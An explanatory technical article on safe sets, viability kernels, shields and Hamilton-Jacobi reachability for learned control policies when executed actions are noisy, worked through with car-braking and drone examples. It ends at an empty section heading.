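# Safe sets and shields for learned control policies when actions are noisy

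## Safe sets, shields and noisy actions

In control theory, a safe set is a set of states from which some controller can keep a system from failing. A shield checks each action before the system takes it, and blocks or replaces any action that would take the system out of a safe set. Engineers combine the two to provide safety guarantees for learned policies, which are trained controllers, usually neural networks, that have no safety proof of their own. Researchers first tried shields on computer games and have only recently moved on to robotics and automated driving, according to the survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024).

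Safe sets and shields both rely on predicting what each action will do. In physical systems that prediction is never exact. Wind pushes a drone sideways, a wheel slips, or a motor delivers slightly less force than commanded. The random difference between the action commanded and the action carried out is called action noise, and a guarantee that leaves it out may not hold on the real machine.

### A car and a wall

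A state is the list of numbers that, together with future actions, determines what the system does next. For a car driving straight at a wall, the state is the distance d to the wall and the speed v. An action is what the controller chooses at each moment, in this case how hard to brake or accelerate. The dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. In discrete time, they are x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state, u is the action and t is the time step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

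Designers must then choose the failure set, which contains the states that the system must never enter. For the car, these are the states with d below zero. All other states make up the allowed set. This choice is an input to the mathematics. A shield can keep a drone out of every state that its designers marked as a collision, but, as Koenighofer and colleagues point out, it cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

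Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², and that the brakes do exactly what the controller commands. The car stops in 2 seconds, at an average speed of 5 m/s, so it needs 10 m. In general a car that brakes at rate a from speed v stops after v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, and it covers v²/(2a). The safe set is therefore every state with

d ≥ v²/(2a).

At 20 m/s the same car needs 40 m.

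When the car is 8 m from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s, its state is allowed because it has not hit anything. But even with the brakes fully on, it reaches the wall after about 1.1 seconds, at about 4.5 m/s. Every state before the impact is allowed, so a monitor that only compared the current state with the failure set would raise no alarm until the car hit the wall. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that a controller that merely stays outside the failure set at each step may reach a state where no action satisfies that constraint.

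Some actions take the car out of the safe set. Suppose the controller chooses a new action every tenth of a second, and the car is at 10.5 m, moving at 10 m/s. If it coasts for one step, it will be at 9.5 m, still moving at 10 m/s, and can no longer avoid a crash. If it brakes at 2.5 m/s² for that step, it stays in the safe set with less than a centimetre to spare, so braking at 2.4 m/s² is not enough.

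### The viability kernel and reachable sets

For the car, simple algebra gave the largest possible safe set. In general, this set is called the viability kernel, which Massiani and colleagues define as the set of states from which at least one controller avoids the failure set for all time. It contains every other safe set because each state in a safe set has some controller that avoids failure forever, and so meets the kernel's definition. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* gives the same argument for systems with no control input.

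The concept comes from viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed from 1976 onwards and set out in his 1991 book *Viability Theory*. The theory came from biology and the social sciences, where systems change by chance but must stay within limits set by their environment. Engineers kept the mathematics and replaced the limits of survival with a failure set.

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the kernel with a toy spaceship that hovers above the ground, where gravity grows stronger near the surface. The ship has five possible states, of which state 5 is a crash, and at each step it can fire its thrusters at one of two levels or fall. States 1, 2 and 3 form the kernel. In state 4 the ship has not yet crashed, but even full thrust cannot prevent a crash. In state 3 the ship can hold its position forever but can never climb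 back to states 1 and 2, so a state can be safe even if the ship cannot return from it to other safe states.

Heim and colleagues also define the viable set, which matters more for a shield than the kernel does. It contains every state-action pair whose next state lies in the kernel. For the car at 10.5 m and 10 m/s, braking at 2.5 m/s² is viable, but coasting is not. The two sets determine each other, since a state belongs to the kernel exactly when it has at least one viable action.

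Much of the engineering literature derives the same object from reachable sets. The forward reachable set contains every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states after a given time, using any inputs available to it. It works well for checking whether a particular controller is safe, by fixing the controller, letting only the disturbances vary, and seeing whether the resulting set intersects the failure set. But it is a poor test of whether a state is safe. When the car is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, it can hit the wall within two seconds by coasting, yet the state is in the kernel because the car can also stop.

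A backward reachable set is computed backward in time from a target. The term has two meanings, which Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023) distinguish in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*. The maximal set contains the states from which a controller can steer the system into the target despite the worst disturbance, and it is useful when the target is a goal. The minimal set contains the states from which no controller can avoid the target, and it is useful when the target is an obstacle. For the car and the wall, the minimal set consists of all states with d < v²/(2a).

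If the target is the failure set and there is no time limit, the viability kernel is everything outside the minimal backward reachable set (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025, *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*). The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the states that lead to the target at exactly the end of a period from those that lead to it at any moment during the period, and calls the latter a reachable tube. A safety check must use the tube, because a drone that hits a building after one second has crashed, wherever it is after two.

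The kernel of the failure set can also differ from the maximal backward set of a goal. Heim and colleagues give the example of a walking robot standing upright behind obstacles that block its way to the goal. The robot can avoid falling forever, so it is in the kernel, but it cannot reach the goal.

### What a shield does

A shield applies the viable set at run time. When the policy proposes action u in state x, the shield predicts the next state and allows the action if that state is in the safe set; otherwise it substitutes an action that passes the test. In 2015, Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching such a component to computer systems in general. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error using a reward signal. The paper's shield either gives the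 policy a list of permitted actions beforehand or corrects its choice afterwards.

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance from a specification of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment. One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. Once the valve moves, it must stay in its new position for three seconds. The shield blocks the policy from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. The policy is meant to save energy, but the shield can be built without knowing how energy use depends on the water level.

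The example shows why a shield needs a model of the system but not of the policy. The safe set and the prediction of the next state both come from the system's dynamics. The policy only proposes an action, and whether the shield accepts it doesn't depend on how it was chosen. The main attraction of the method is therefore that it works even when the policy is a neural network that is too large to analyse or is still being trained. However, the safety guarantee then depends entirely on the model. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) state in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield keeps decisions safe "within the assumed model".

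The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the same arrangement for robots. A learned policy proposes actions, an independent mechanism authorises them, and the system needs a fallback when the search for a safe correction fails. The survey also warns that the mechanism may not be fully independent, since a fault in shared power, memory or state estimation can disable both the policy and its safeguard at once.

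### When the system executes a different action

With noisy actions, the system executes a different action from the one the shield approved. Suppose the noise adds an error w to the command u. A shield built on noise-free dynamics approves u because f(x, u) lies in the kernel, but the system moves to f(x, u + w), which the shield did not check. The car at 10.5 m, for example, needed at least about 2.5 m/s² of braking for one step. A shield would approve a command for exactly that much, but if the brakes delivered only 2.4 m/s², the car would leave the safe set permanently.

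Noise makes the safe set wrong as well as the check. A state belongs to the noise-free kernel if some sequence of later actions avoids failure, but noise will disturb those actions too. Heim and colleagues measure how much this matters in each state by the quantity of viable actions available there. An error in execution is likely to be harmless when many actions are viable, but the controller has to be exact when only one is. Full braking is the car's only viable action everywhere on the edge of its kernel, which is where a shield has to intervene.

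Action noise takes several forms. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) treats two. In the first, the system carries out a different action with some fixed probability; in the second, a disturbance is added to the chosen action. The paper treats the disturbances as adversarial, assuming the worst choice each time. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the sum of command and disturbance may fall outside the range of inputs the controller is permitted to use, so a proof that assumes permitted inputs no longer applies. It also notes that an error in the estimated state has the same effect as an additive error in the action, because the controller commands a different action than it would if it knew the true state.

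### What is known about the noise

Any remedy depends on what the designer knows, so it helps to distinguish randomness in the world from ignorance about it. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) explain the difference with a car in *Decision-making under uncertainty*. If the same force is applied to the car repeatedly, it will reach a slightly different speed each time because of many small effects that nobody can track. This randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more data will not remove it. If the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, that uncertainty is epistemic. The car has one definite mass, which weighing it would reveal, but until then nothing justifies treating some values as more probable than others. Most problems with action noise involve both kinds of uncertainty, since an action's results are random and their probabilities are known only roughly.

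Four states of knowledge follow: a bound on the noise, its full distribution, an estimate of the distribution from data, or nothing.

With a bound, the designer knows a limit that the noise never exceeds but assumes nothing about how often each value occurs. The water tank is an example, since its inflow and outflow have known ranges but no assigned probabilities. The calculation assumes that the noise always takes the worst permitted value. Koenighofer and colleagues apply it to a delivery drone on a grid, where the wind may turn a move north into a move north-east. A cell next to a building counts as dangerous if, for every action the drone could choose, some permitted gust would carry it into the wall. The guarantee is absolute as long as the noise stays within the bound. However, the method is cautious because it gives a rare gust as much weight as a frequent one.

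Knowing the full distribution lets the designer ask for a probability. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which each state and action fixes the probabilities of the next state. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend this view for sensors and actuators that fail now and then: to ignore the failures is too optimistic, and to assume constant failure leaves no useful action. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, carried the viability kernel over to this setting. Their stochastic viability kernel at level β is the set

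{ x₀ : some feedback rule gives P( x(t) is allowed for t = 0, …, T ) ≥ β },

where a feedback rule picks each action from the current time and state, and T is the last step that counts. If the noise can take only one value, the definition returns the ordinary kernel over that period. If β is 1 and every possible sequence of noise has some positive probability, it returns the worst-case kernel, since a rule that fails on even one sequence falls short.

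Doyen and De Lara add a small example in which minor risks accumulate. A system must stay at −1, 0 or 1. At each step the controller adds or subtracts 1, and then the noise adds 1 with probability 1%, subtracts 1 with probability 1%, and otherwise does nothing. From either edge the controller can step back towards 0, and no noise will then push the system out. From 0 it has to step to an edge, where it runs a 1% risk of going over. The system is at 0 on about every second step, so in 40 steps it runs that risk about 20 times, and it stays allowed throughout with a probability of about 82%. (The paper prints 67%. Its transition matrix leaves the system at 0 on 98% of steps, where the stated dynamics would move it to an edge.)

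Designers seldom know the true distribution and have only a record of past runs or a simulator. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) warn against computing a shield from estimated probabilities as if they were exact, because sampling error undermines the guarantee. They instead estimate a set of probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence, and require safety for every member of the set. The guarantee then depends on both the probability that the set contains the true values and the probability that the system stays safe if it does. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt and colleagues (2026) assume they know which transitions are possible but not how likely each one is. They update the shield as the policy explores, so it may begin very restrictive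 and loosen as the estimates improve.

In the last case, the designer has no model, no bound and no data. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, describe learning policies that robustly respect constraints under unknown disturbances as an open question. Heim and colleagues present an algorithm that learns which actions are viable by trying them, and uses its current estimate to avoid those that look risky. This greatly reduces failures during learning but gives no guarantee until the estimate has converged. They recommend it for systems that are hard to model and whose failures are costly but not critical.

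## Describing the noise and choosing what to guarantee

Before computing a safe set for a noisy system, an engineer has to find out how executed actions differ from commanded ones, and then choose which guarantee to prove. The noise limits this choice because some forms of it rule out the strongest guarantees, whatever the controller does.

### Reading the noise from a log

The usual starting point is a log of commands and of the motions that followed them. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, keep such a log for robot arms under vision-language-action policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each step they put the commanded and the measured change in the gripper's pose on the same scale and compute

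residual = executed motion − commanded motion.

Residuals can be large on real machines. *HWAM* (2026) compares commanded joint angles with those the robot's sensors measured after execution. The average gap was 4.42 degrees on a mobile humanoid and 0.65 degrees on a stationary robot with two arms. Some of this is lag, since a joint may still be moving when the sensor reads it. But the gaps were still 2.89 and 0.40 degrees when the commands were roughly constant, so lag explains only a minor part.

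A log covers only the conditions in which the engineer recorded it. *SPINDLE* (2026), a method for correcting robot motions in real time, takes its baseline from runs without added disturbance. An arm that was empty during those runs may behave differently once it carries a load. The residual also contains sensor error, which the engineer should not count as action noise in a safety computation.

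### Five forms of action noise

The simplest form is additive error:

executed action = u + w,

where u is the command and w has the same distribution for every command and every state. In a log, the residuals then have the same centre and the same spread at all commands. A centre away from zero is a constant bias, which the engineer can subtract from later commands, so that only the spread remains as noise.

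The spread a system can tolerate depends on how strongly it can correct itself. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained a simulated runner with a recovery controller that steps in to prevent falls, and added Gaussian noise to every action, including the recovery controller's. The average number of falls was 164 without noise, 182 at a standard deviation of 0.05, and 388 at 0.10. At 0.20, when the noise was about as large as the recovery controller's own actions, it was 1,659. The counts varied widely between training runs, and the difference between 164 and 182 could be due to chance.

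Gain error is proportional to the command:

executed action = (1 + η)u.

The residuals are zero when the command is zero and spread out as it grows. If η is constant, the executed action is the command multiplied by a gain of 1 + η, and the engineer can correct for it by dividing the command by that gain. *SPINDLE* fits one gain per axis by least squares. Letting the axes influence each other reduced the error on unseen data only from 1.41 to 1.33 mm, so the method keeps the simpler model. A constant gain does not explain the remaining error of more than a millimetre, which a noise model would still have to describe.

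If the brakes of the car from the previous section deliver 4% less deceleration than commanded, full braking drops from 5 m/s² to 4.8 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car then needs 10.4 m to stop instead of 10 m.

In random replacement, the system usually obeys and occasionally does something else:

executed action = u with probability 1 − ρ, and another action with probability ρ.

This is the first of the two models that Tessler and colleagues treat, and *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) develops it further. Since both works assume the worst replacement, the designer needs to know only how often replacements happen. A log contains many residuals near zero and a few large ones, so summarising them by a mean and a standard deviation is dangerous. Suppose a car's brakes fail completely on 1% of steps while the controller commands 5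 m/s². The average braking is 4.95 m/s² and the standard deviation is about 0.5 m/s². Under a Gaussian with those values, a complete failure is about ten standard deviations from the mean and would practically never happen, even though it happens on one step in a hundred.

State-dependent noise changes with the situation of the machine:

executed action = u + σ(x)w,

where σ(x) sets the strength of the noise in state x. The average error can depend on the state too. To find either effect, the engineer sorts the residuals by state and compares the groups. Lee and colleagues model two physical causes. Joint friction is highest near zero speed, so slow movements tend to fall short. An arm that misjudges the weight of its load has an error that depends on its joint angles, since gravity pulls harder on an outstretched arm. A single average spread for all states makes the safety computation too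 optimistic exactly where the noise is strongest.

Noise correlated in time depends on its own past. A simple model is

w(t+1) = φw(t) + ε(t),

where φ lies between 0 and 1 and the ε(t) are independent. In a log, each residual resembles the one before. Gears with some slack have a memory of this kind: when the motor reverses, the joint stands still until the motor has taken up the slack. Lee and colleagues point out that this error never exceeds half the width of the slack, so it comes with a noise bound even though it depends on earlier motion. They also simulate joints whose friction or slack drifts steadily as the robot's temperature changes.

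Correlated errors add up to more than independent ones, which partly cancel. With φ = 0.9, the sum of many errors has a standard deviation about 4.4 times as large as it would if errors of the same size were independent. Many proofs nevertheless assume independence, including those in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023). The standard remedy is to make w part of the state, so that only the independent ε(t) counts as noise. This makes the state larger, and the controller can only estimate part of it.

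Real logs often contain a mix of these forms. For instance, when people steer robots by hand, their corrections are correlated in time and grow with the distance moved, according to research on human movement cited in *Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Independent additive noise is popular mainly because it is easy to work with. Lee and colleagues criticise earlier robustness tests for adding synthetic noise to the commands, since real execution errors vary with the robot's state and recent motion.

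### Four statements to prove

Once the engineer has a noise model, they can choose from four common guarantees. The last two rows of the table apply to a bounded allowed set.

| Guarantee | Statement | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The system stays allowed for ever under every noise sequence within the bound | A noise bound that always holds |
| Safety probability over N steps | P(x(t) is allowed for t = 0, …, N) ≥ 1 − ε | The noise distribution, or enough about it to limit the risk |
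| Safety for ever with some probability | P(x(t) is allowed for all t) ≥ p | The distribution, and a region that the system can reach and then never leaves |
| Safety for ever with probability one | P(x(t) is allowed for all t) = 1 | A start from which the system is certain to stay allowed |

The worst-case guarantee does not require the noise to be independent, because it covers every noise sequence within the bound, including correlated ones. This makes it a natural choice for slack gears.

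The probability of staying safe for N steps also depends on the starting state. Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, define it for a single starting state. Laurenti and Lahijanian take the lowest value over a set of starting states, which is a stronger claim if the set includes states near the edge of the safe set. Computing this probability exactly requires stochastic dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step.

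The engineer can avoid specifying the whole distribution by accepting a larger safety margin. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that uses only the mean and variance of the safety margin after the next step. To limit the risk of that step to δ, the mean margin has to be at least √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations. For δ = 0.001 that is about 32 standard deviations, compared with about 3.1 if the engineer knows the margin is Gaussian. If the engineer has only samples of the noise, the guarantee also comes with a confidence level, as does any guarantee based on estimated probabilities.

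### Why safety for ever often has probability zero

Laurenti and Lahijanian explain that, over an infinite time, the safety probability is zero unless the allowed set contains a region that the system never leaves. If there is such a region, the safety probability is the chance of reaching it without failing first. With additive Gaussian noise and a bounded allowed set, the safety probability is zero because Gaussian noise has unbounded support, meaning that disturbances can be arbitrarily large. From every allowed state, the chance that a disturbance throws the system out of the set is at least some fixed number q > 0. The chance of surviving n steps is therefore at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

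Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, proved a general version for a fixed controller, a closed and bounded allowed set, and dynamics that satisfy a mild continuity condition. The probability of staying in the allowed set forever is zero from every state exactly when no part of the set is absorbing, where an absorbing part is one that the system is certain never to leave once inside. They also showed that if the probability of staying in the allowed set for m steps is at most r < 1 from every state, the probability of staying for km steps is at most rᵏ.

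A system's probability of staying in its allowed set forever can be zero without this mattering in practice. For example, suppose the allowed set runs from −1 to 1 on a line, and the state changes by u + w at each step, where u is the control input and w is zero-mean Gaussian noise. The best a controller can do is aim for 0 at every step, which makes the next state equal to w. The system will still leave the set eventually with probability one, but the average time this takes depends on the standard deviation of w. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the average is about 16,000 steps, or 26 minutes at ten steps per second. If it is 0.1, the average is about 200 trillion years at the same rate.

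Conversely, a tiny change to a process can invalidate a guarantee for all time. Tkachev and Abate take a process that can stay in the allowed set for ever and add a small probability, at each step, of a jump that may land outside that set. However small that probability is, the chance of staying in the set for ever drops to zero. Random replacement can have this effect. If it causes a failure once in a million steps, the risk over 1,000 steps is 0.1%, but over infinite time failure is certain.

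The result depends on the allowed set being bounded. If a car keeps reversing away from the wall, the disturbance required to make it crash keeps growing, so it may have a positive chance of never crashing even though every state carries some risk. The result also depends on the form of the noise. If a parked car has only gain error and the controller commands zero, the car executes exactly zero, even when η is Gaussian, so it never leaves the parked state. With additive error, the car would keep receiving small pushes.

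### The correction by So, Clark and Fan

A digital controller can't change its action between steps, so even unlimited force cannot cancel noise that arrives in that interval. Much of control theory assumes continuous time, where the controller reacts while the noise is still acting. A system can sometimes stay safe forever with probability one in that setting, but a published theorem made the conditions look much easier to meet than they are.

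The noise in this setting is Brownian motion W, a continuous random path. Over any period of length t it changes by a Gaussian amount with mean zero and variance t, independently of its past. Let h be a function of the state that is positive inside the allowed set and zero on its edge. It changes according to

dh = μ dt + σ dW.

The drift μ is the average rate of change, which the controller influences, and σ is the strength of the noise.

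Without noise, a common safety condition is μ ≥ −h. It lets h shrink at a rate no greater than its current value, so h stays at or above h(0)e^(−t) and never reaches zero. A function that certifies safety through such a condition on its rate of change is called a barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) stated that the same condition keeps a noisy system in the allowed states forever with probability one. Automatica published the theorem in 2021, and several later papers relied on it.

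In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, Nishimura and Hoshino (2022) noticed that the theorem contradicted another published result, and gave an example that met the theorem's condition but could still leave the allowed set. In *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, Clark and Fan (2023) then traced the error.

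Their counterexample is Brownian motion with no control. The allowed set is x ≥ 0, and h(x) = x. The drift is zero, so the condition reads 0 ≥ −x, which is true for every positive x. By the theorem, Brownian motion would never become negative. But a path that starts at 0 is negative at any given later time with probability one half. Starting further inside only delays the exit. A path that starts at x = 1 reaches 0 by time 1 with probability 32% and by time 100 with probability 92%. As Nishimura and Hoshino observed in their example, the condition misses this because noise enters the drift of h only through the curvature of h, and a straight line has none.

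The flaw in the proof is an induction that does not cover all of time. Clark chose a level θ no higher than the starting value of h and divided time at the moments when h crosses that level. He then constructed a second process and argued that h stays above it on each interval between crossings in turn. This covers all of time only if the crossing times go to infinity. But as soon as a Brownian path reaches a level, it crosses it infinitely often within any period, however short. For their example, So and colleagues show that all the crossing times after the start therefore coincide. The induction goes through infinitely many intervals of length zero and never gets past the moment when the path first reaches the level.

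Clark's paper also contains a theorem about reciprocal barrier functions, such as B = 1/h, which grow without limit at the edge of the allowed set. Its proof used the same induction. So and colleagues could neither complete that proof nor find a counterexample, but they proved the theorem in another way. Written in terms of h, it gives the repaired condition

μ − σ²/h ≥ −h²α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Close to the edge the right-hand side vanishes, so the drift has to be at least about σ²/h. Nishimura and Hoshino had arrived at the same extra term a year earlier.

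A rough calculation shows why the drift has to grow like 1/h. Noise of strength σ takes about h²/σ² to move the system the distance h to the edge. To push the system back by the same distance in that time, the drift must be about σ²/h.

A drift away from the edge can become infinite there and still fail to keep the system from reaching it. The drifts that So and colleagues consider have the form μ = γσ²/hᵖ. If p is below 1 and the noise does not fade away, the system reaches the edge with positive probability. A drift that grows like 1/√h, for example, grows too slowly to prevent this. The system never reaches the edge if p = 1 and γ is at least 1/2, or if p is greater than 1 and γ is positive.

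### What this means for actuators with limits

Nishimura and Hoshino conclude that for safety with probability one, either the noise must vanish at the edge of the allowed set or the control must in general grow without limit there. No motor can deliver the unlimited force that the second option requires. Wang, Teter and colleagues (2025), in *Set Invariance with Probability One for Controlled Diffusion*, construct such controls. To keep Brownian motion between 0 and 1 forever, their method gives the control π cot(πx), whose magnitude is about 100 at a distance of 0.01 from either boundary and about 1,000 at 0.001. Failing their test does not prove that no controller exists, although they present the test as exact. By the growth rates that So and colleagues derived, doubling this control also keeps the path inside, but the method does not find the doubled control.

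When the control has a limit, the system can reach the edge of the safe set, so it is useful to calculate how likely that is. Suppose a drone starts at height h and can climb at no more than μ = 1 metre per second, while gusts disturb its height with strength σ = 1, in units of metres and seconds. If it always climbs at full speed, the probability that it ever touches the ground is exp(−2μh/σ²), which is 14% from a height of 1 m and 0.25% from 3 m. If there is also a ceiling to avoid, the drone will eventually hit either the ground or the ceiling, no matter how it is controlled.

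Noise can plausibly vanish at the edge of the safe set. Under pure gain error, the noise is proportional to the command, so it shrinks to zero at the edge if the command does. This keeps the system inside the set only if nothing else, such as wind or the system's own momentum, carries it outwards.

*Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) explains that barrier functions that guarantee safety with probability one can require very high control effort, while those that need less effort give probability bounds that become weak over long periods. When an actuator has limits and the additive noise is persistent, the strongest claim that can be justified is usually a probability of staying safe over a stated number of steps.

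### Risk per step and risk per run

A finite guarantee has to specify the period its probability covers. A shield usually limits the risk of each step, but the user cares about the risk over the whole run. If each step has an independent 0.001 risk of failure, the risk over a run of 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At ten steps per second, that run lasts 100 seconds.

Mestres and colleagues give the conversion in both directions. If the risk at each step is at most δ from every allowed state, the system stays allowed for N steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴺ. To keep the risk of the whole run below ε, it is enough that

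δ ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/N).

To keep the total risk at 1% over 1,000 steps, the per-step risk δ has to be about 0.00001. Over an hour at ten steps per second, it has to be about 0.0000003. Limits this small depend on the far tail of the noise distribution, and a log of ordinary length contains almost no data from that tail.

The lower bound is often pessimistic, because a system spends much of its time in states where the risk is far below δ. It can also be wrong if δ is only an average over many runs, because the formula requires the risk to be at most δ at every step, whatever has happened before. Correlated noise can violate this requirement, since one bad gust makes another more likely. If an engineer knows only that each step fails in 0.1% of runs, the risk over 1,000 steps could be as low as 0.1%, if the same runs fail at every step, or as high as 100%, if different runs fail at each step.

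## Computing a safe set for noise with a known bound

If the action noise never exceeds a known limit b, the worst-case guarantee becomes possible. The set to compute is the robust viability kernel, which contains every state from which some controller can provide that guarantee.

### A game against the worst noise

The computation treats control as a game. The controller picks commands to keep the system in allowed states, and an imaginary opponent picks noise values within the bound to drive it out. A controller that succeeds against the best opponent also succeeds against real noise, which is not adversarial, as long as that noise stays within the bound.

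To find the kernel, start with the allowed set K₀ and shrink it repeatedly:

Kₙ₊₁ = { x in Kₙ : for some command u, f(x, u + w) is in Kₙ for every |w| ≤ b }.

K₁ is the set of states from which the controller can guarantee staying in allowed states for one step, K₂ is the set from which it can guarantee this for two steps, and so on. The process ends when a pass removes no states, and the remaining set is the kernel. If there are finitely many states, the process must end, because every earlier pass removes at least one.

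Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, compute a safe set without noise for a model of a hopping leg, using a table of 800 states by 800 landing angles. They delete each combination of state and angle whose next state is no longer in the set, then each state that has no combinations left, and repeat. To include noise, one deletes a combination if any noise value within the bound leads out of the set. The remaining combinations give the actions a shield may allow in each state.

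The safe set depends on whether the controller chooses its command before or after seeing the noise. Suppose a system must stay at −1, 0 or 1. At each step the controller adds or subtracts 1, and then noise also adds or subtracts 1. From 0, noise in the same direction as the command moves the system to 2 or −2, so the first pass removes 0. From 1, the command −1 leads to either 1 or −1, as does the command +1 from −1. The second pass therefore removes nothing, and the kernel is {−1, 1}. If the controller could see the noise before choosing, it could cancel it, and all three positions would be safe.

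A shield has to approve a command before the machine carries it out, so when actions are noisy, the safe-set computation must fix the controller's command before the noise. Reversing that order would certify position 0 as safe, even though the system can fail on the next step from there.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write the same game with numbers in place of sets:

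V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state) },

where g(x) is the present safety margin, negative in the failure set. V(x) is the smallest margin that the controller can guarantee for all time, and the kernel is the set where V ≥ 0. The minimum over w stands inside the maximum over u, so the noise value may depend on the command.

### Braking with noise

Take the car that can brake at 5 m/s², and let additive noise change its braking by up to b. The worst case is always a loss of the full b, so the car can count on only 5 − b, and the robust safe set is

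d ≥ v²/(2(5 − b)).

At 10 m/s, the stopping distance is 10 m without noise, 12.5 m with a noise bound of 1 m/s², 16.7 m with a bound of 2 m/s², and 50 m with a bound of 4 m/s². With a bound of 5 m/s², the noise can cancel the brakes, so no state in which the car is moving towards the wall is safe, at any distance.

The shield also becomes stricter. At 13 m and 10 m/s, a noise-free shield lets the car coast for another tenth of a second. A shield built for a bound of 1 m/s² requires a braking command of just under 3 m/s², because the brakes may deliver only about 2 m/s².

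The form of the noise affects this check even when it doesn't change the safe set. If the brakes deliver between 80% and 120% of the command, full braking still yields at least 4 m/s², so the safe set is the same as for additive noise of 1 m/s². But smaller commands have smaller errors, so at 13 m a command of about 2.5 m/s² is enough.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

In continuous time the iteration turns into a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from x to the failure set, counted as negative inside it. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, state the equation as

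min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w), ℓ(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x).

Here f is the rate of change of the state, and V(x, t) is the system's smallest distance to the failure set between t and a final time T, under the best control and the worst noise. The first term keeps V constant along the resulting path until the closest approach. The second keeps V from exceeding the current distance to the failure set. The noise may depend on past and present commands, but not on future ones.

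For the car, the solution over a period long enough to stop is V = d − v²/(2(5 − b)). V rises by 1 per metre of distance and falls by v/(5 − b) per unit of speed. Under full braking and the worst noise, distance shrinks at rate v and speed at rate 5 − b. The falling distance changes V at rate −v and the falling speed changes it at rate +v, which sum to zero, as the equation requires.

When the command and the noise enter f as separate added terms, the maximum and the minimum act on different terms, so their order does not matter. The order did matter in the three-position example because the command there stayed fixed for a whole step. A digital controller also holds each command fixed for a whole step, so a safe set computed from the continuous equation can be slightly too large for it.

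### The cost of grids

Standard solvers store V at the points of a grid, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 51 points per variable, a grid has 2,601 points for two variables, 6.8 million for four, and 17.6 billion for six. Storing one copy of V on the six-variable grid takes about 70 gigabytes. A drone with twelve variables would need about 3 × 10²⁰ points. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables.

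Faster hardware helps below that limit. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a pursuit problem with four variables on one workstation graphics processor. This took 16 milliseconds with 31 grid points per variable and 0.22 seconds with 51. At the coarser resolution, a robot could recompute its safe set at every control step, for instance when its estimate of the wind changes. Weekly and Bayen write that they "only move the constants", so computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

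A grid solution is an approximation. In the four-variable problem, their unsafe set was initially about 7% smaller than the one an established solver computed for the same equation. The difference fell to at most 0.6% once both programs treated the grid's edges the same way and used the same numerical smoothing.

Uncertainty about the state adds further variables. Paudel and Borquez include the covariance of the state estimate, which requires six more variables if three state variables are uncertain. They guarantee that the system is outside the failure set with the chosen probability at each moment, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it stays outside for the whole run.

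*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the grid by training a neural network to satisfy the discrete-time game equation, working backwards from the final time, on problems with up to 80 variables. Training penalises the network more heavily for rating a state as safe when it fails in simulation than for the opposite error. This makes false certificates rarer but does not rule them out. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes that learned methods of this kind produce approximate safe sets without formal guarantees.

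### Robust barrier functions

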